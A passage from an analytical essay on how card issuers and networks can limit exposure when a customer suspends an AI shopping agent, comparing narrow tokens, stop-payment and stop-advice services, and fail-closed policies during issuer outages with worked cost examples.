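Giving credentials a short life also limits exposure. Suppose an agent gets four credentials a day, each for a $60 purchase and valid for 30 minutes. Even if each one stays unused until it expires, the agent has a live credential for only two hours out of 24. A suspension at a random time would leave one live credential in about 8% of cases, for an average exposure of $5. A standing token with a $500 monthly limit could expose the whole $500.

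Narrow tokens don't stop late charges, because a hotel that the agent booked with a 30-minute token can still collect payment weeks later.

### Cancelling open approvals

Some late charges would stop if the merchant reversed every unused approval when a customer suspended her card. The issuer can't do this itself, because Mastercard's reversals have to come from the merchant's side. The issuer could send the merchant a warning, but the merchant would decide whether to cancel the approval.

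Automatic cancellation would be unfair to a shop that had already shipped the order. It would be better to ask the customer which orders she recognizes, and cancel only the others that are still in the warehouse. The kettle shop could then cancel a thief's order and still send the customer her own.

A shop can also check the card again before shipping the order by sending the issuer a zero-amount request. Visa introduced these requests as an electronic replacement for the paper Card Recovery Bulletin, according to Visa's *Proper Account Verification Message Processing Reminders* (2019). If the issuer replies on Wednesday that the card is no longer valid, the shop can hold the kettle and contact the customer.

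This isn't worth doing for every order. Suppose a check costs 2 cents, one customer in 1,000 suspends her card between ordering and shipping, and thieves placed one in five of those orders. A check then prevents a loss in one order out of 5,000. By the same rule as for telephone authorization, the break-even amount is $0.02 × 5,000, or $100. Checking is worthwhile for a $400 camera but not for an $80 kettle. The shop would also delay four honest orders for every one from a thief.

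Mastercard plans to remove much of the gap between approval and clearing. In The Paypers' *Strategic talks*, an interview from the MPE 2026 payments conference, it describes clearing payments instantly, in parallel with authorization. Far fewer charges would then arrive days after a suspension. The customer wouldn't necessarily spend less, though, because by noon she would already have paid for the kettle she ordered at 11:50 and would need a refund. Hotels and car rental firms would presumably still need another arrangement, since they don't know the final amount in advance.

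### Ending subscriptions and withholding new card numbers

A customer who suspends her agent may also want to end the subscriptions it started. Visa lets issuers stop these payments at authorization, clearing and settlement. If a merchant submits a charge without authorization (a force post), Visa checks for a stop instruction at clearing and, if it finds one, returns the charge to the acquirer. The issuer can cancel the instruction if the customer changes her mind.

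Choosing how much to stop is difficult. The service normally covers charges that merchants start, according to Checkout.com's help page *What is the Visa Stop Payment Service (VSPS)?*, but an issuer can extend it to everything from one merchant. That would prevent the agent from placing new orders there with the same card, but it would also block the customer's own orders. *VSPS*, a guide from the dispute-software company Quavo, describes another option, which cancels all recurring and installment payments on an account. This option is meant for closed accounts, and using it to stop an agent would probably also cancel payments for the customer's phone contract.

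Neither option covers only the agreements that one agent made. An issuer could let customers stop just those agreements by keeping a list of subscriptions that began with the agent's token. When the customer suspended the agent, the app could show her the list and let her choose which to stop. The issuer would then place a separate instruction for each merchant. The list would be incomplete if the agent had also used cards stored with merchants.

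If the issuer replaces the card, it can also stop selected merchants from getting the new details, which Visa calls a stop advice. This blocks only the update, not charges, so a merchant that gets the new number from the customer can still use it. Issuers can place stop advices through Visa's existing online tool or a newer software interface. To use the newer interface, an issuer must already be sending card changes to Visa's updater, according to Visa's *VAU Issuer Stop Advice API FAQs*.

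Using both services is safer than using either alone, because the stop instruction blocks the charge and the stop advice keeps the new number from a merchant that might charge it under a different name.

When an issuer replaces a card, the token service can link the old card's tokens to the new number, so the issuer needs to handle tokens separately. Mastercard lets issuers choose which tokens to update. An issuer could delete the suspended agent's token and move the others to the new number, so the customer's phone and grocery account keep working.

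Issuers that withhold updated card details can create costs for merchants. In 2026, Mastercard introduced a fee that encourages merchants to keep stored cards current. The fee is $0.09 per applicable transaction in the United States and Canada, according to TabaPay's *Upcoming Billing Change*. It is unclear whether a merchant has to pay when the issuer deliberately withheld the update.

A temporary suspension usually doesn't produce a new card number, so an updater has nothing to send. The issuer needs a stop advice only if it later replaces the card.

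### Should agents' purchases fail closed?

Most of these remedies affect only credentials that someone has suspended. Declining all agents' purchases during an outage affects everyone with an agent, so it needs a stronger justification. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The network can identify agents' purchases.
2. Declining them does little harm.
3. The loss prevented is greater than the loss from declining good purchases.

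**Identification** works for tokens issued through the networks' agent programs. In Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, a shop can also recognize approved agents through the service that delivers its web pages, without adding code to its site. An agent that uses an ordinary card number, or a card stored with a shop, can still look like a human customer to the issuer and the network.

If payments failed during outages only for identified agents, some customers might give their agents ordinary card numbers instead. That would make revocation worse even outside outages, because suspending the agent would mean blocking the customer's own card. An issuer could partly solve this by giving agents virtual cards from a separate range of numbers that the network could recognize. There doesn't seem to be a similar solution for stored cards.

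The second premise, **little harm**, is reasonable for many purchases. An agent buying printer ink can try again an hour later, and nobody is waiting at a checkout. A delay could do more harm if the agent is buying the last seat on a flight or medicine that someone needs that evening. The customer can often make these purchases herself with her ordinary card, which the network can still approve. This doesn't help if she is asleep, or if a machine is making payments every few seconds.

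Retries could also make an outage worse. If 10,000 agents each tried again every minute, the issuer would receive 10,000 extra requests a minute while it was recovering. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to an hour, it would receive about 167 a minute. Agent companies would have to build in that delay.

The third premise, that the policy **prevents more loss than it causes**, depends on how many purchases in the outage are on revoked credentials that the network doesn't know about. The break-even share is:

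break-even share = *m* ÷ (1 + *m*)

Here *m* is the profit lost for each dollar of good purchases declined. Suppose shops make 30 cents of profit on each dollar, and buyers abandon one in ten declined purchases. Then *m* is 0.03, and the policy pays for itself only if about 3% of agents' purchases during the outage are on such credentials. If the true share is one in 10,000, it is nearly 300 times too small for the policy to break even.

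An issuer that counted only its own losses would reach a different answer. It can lose the full price of a fraudulent purchase, but it loses only its fee when a good sale doesn't happen. If the fee is 1% and one in ten declined good sales never happens, the issuer breaks even when about one in 1,000 purchases is fraudulent. It could therefore want to decline purchases even when approving them would be better for merchants and customers. This is one justification for Mastercard's minimum limits.

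A failed payment can also lose revenue beyond that sale. Marqeta argues in *Keeping transactions moving* that interrupted payments damage customers' trust and a brand's reputation. Marqeta sells card processing, so it has an interest in making this point, but a customer whose agent misses a flight may well choose another bank's card next time.

The premises seem to all be true only when an unusually high share of credentials has been revoked, such as after someone has taken control of thousands of agents. Declining legitimate purchases for a few hours could then be justified.

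The network rules also give issuers more freedom in an emergency, since Visa and Mastercard both make exceptions for fraud. For example, if an issuer kept its agents' credentials in a separate range of card numbers, Mastercard could decline stand-in requests for that range without affecting plastic cards. In an ordinary outage, the issuer would probably need Mastercard to change its minimum limits before it could decline every agent's purchase.

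### Three policies in the same outage

Suppose an issuer is unreachable for three hours, during which customers attempt 100,000 purchases of $60 each, 4,000 of them through agents. One purchase in 10,000 uses a revoked credential that is missing from the network's records. Under its current instructions, the network would approve 93% of all purchases.

In a second version of the outage, someone has taken control of a firm's agents. The firm has suspended them, but the network hasn't received the suspension. These agents make 1,000 of the 4,000 agent purchases.

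| Policy | Ordinary outage: bad purchases stopped | Ordinary outage: good purchases declined | Hijacked agents: bad purchases stopped | Hijacked agents: good purchases declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed for all cards | $558 | $5.6 million | $56,000 | $5.5 million |
| Fail closed for agents only | $22 | $223,000 | $56,000 | $167,000 |
| Fail closed for agents after a declared emergency | $0 | $0 | $37,000 | $112,000 |

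The last row assumes the issuer or network declares the emergency one hour into the second outage. The amounts for good purchases are the full price, although buyers would complete many of them later. If they later completed nine in ten of the agents' purchases, the emergency policy would stop $37,000 of bad purchases and lose about $11,000 in sales.

Failing closed for all cards is the worst policy. It stops hardly any more bad purchases than the agents-only policy in the second outage, and it leaves people unable to pay for food or fuel, which Sweden and Denmark have worked hard to prevent.

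The agents-only policy is better, but in an ordinary outage it declines about $10,000 of good purchases for every dollar of bad ones it stops. The emergency policy avoids these declines, but in this example it lets through about $19,000 of purchases by hijacked agents before someone declares an emergency.

The declaration also has to reach the network while the issuer's systems are down, so the issuer would need a separate channel, such as a telephone line with agreed passwords, and should prepare the instructions in advance. Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization* describes a tool called Contingency Manager, which lets issuers set up stand-in parameters for events such as scheduled maintenance and cyberattacks. This looks like the closest existing service to an emergency policy, although its settings may still have to meet the minimum limits.

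The best combination is therefore to record every suspension at the network and token service, give agents narrow tokens, and decline all agents' purchases only in a declared emergency. Issuers can already do most of the first two, and both also help in the far more common case where one customer suspends one agent.

### The Monday example with these remedies

Suppose the cardholder has an AI agent with its own token. The agent orders the $80 kettle at 11:50. At noon she sees the charge she doesn't recognize and suspends both her card and the agent, because she doesn't know which credential someone has misused. In this version, the bank has adopted the best combination:

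| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The issuer updates its own record, the exception file and the token record. The app confirms all three within, say, five seconds. |
| 12:01 | The app shows her the agent's subscriptions, and she stops the one she no longer wants. |
| 12:05 | The issuer's computers go down. |
| 12:10 | Someone tries to buy the $60 headphones. The token service rejects the agent's token, and the network declines the card number. |
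| Wednesday | The shop ships the kettle and collects $80. |

New online purchases stop about five seconds after the suspension and stay blocked when the issuer goes down five minutes later. The five seconds are a guess, because neither Visa nor Mastercard publishes a measured time. The merchant can still collect payment for the kettle, as can any merchant whose sale the issuer approved before noon.

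The result is worse if the outage starts at 11:58, because the bank may be unable to send the suspension anywhere until its systems return at 13:00. One customer's suspension wouldn't justify declaring an emergency, so the network would keep approving purchases within its limits.

| Credential and situation | Delay before new purchases stop | Exposure, besides the $80 kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent token or card number, and the suspension reaches the network | About 5 seconds | Any purchase in those seconds |
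| Agent token, with no way to reach the token service | Up to 1 hour | $60, if the agent holds one unused credential for that amount |
| Card number, with no way to reach the exception file | Up to 1 hour | $100 on an enhanced U.S. debit card with the lowest stand-in totals |
| Plastic card with an offline function, in a shop with no connection | Until the offline limit runs out, the card expires or the issuer blocks the chip | The remaining offline limit, such as SEK 5,000 |

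In the second row, she could cut the delay from an hour to seconds by suspending the agent in its own app, if the app can still reach the token service. The company that runs the agent would also have to stop requesting new credentials, or the agent could replace the expired one. In the third row, she has no such alternative, and the delay would last as long as the outage.
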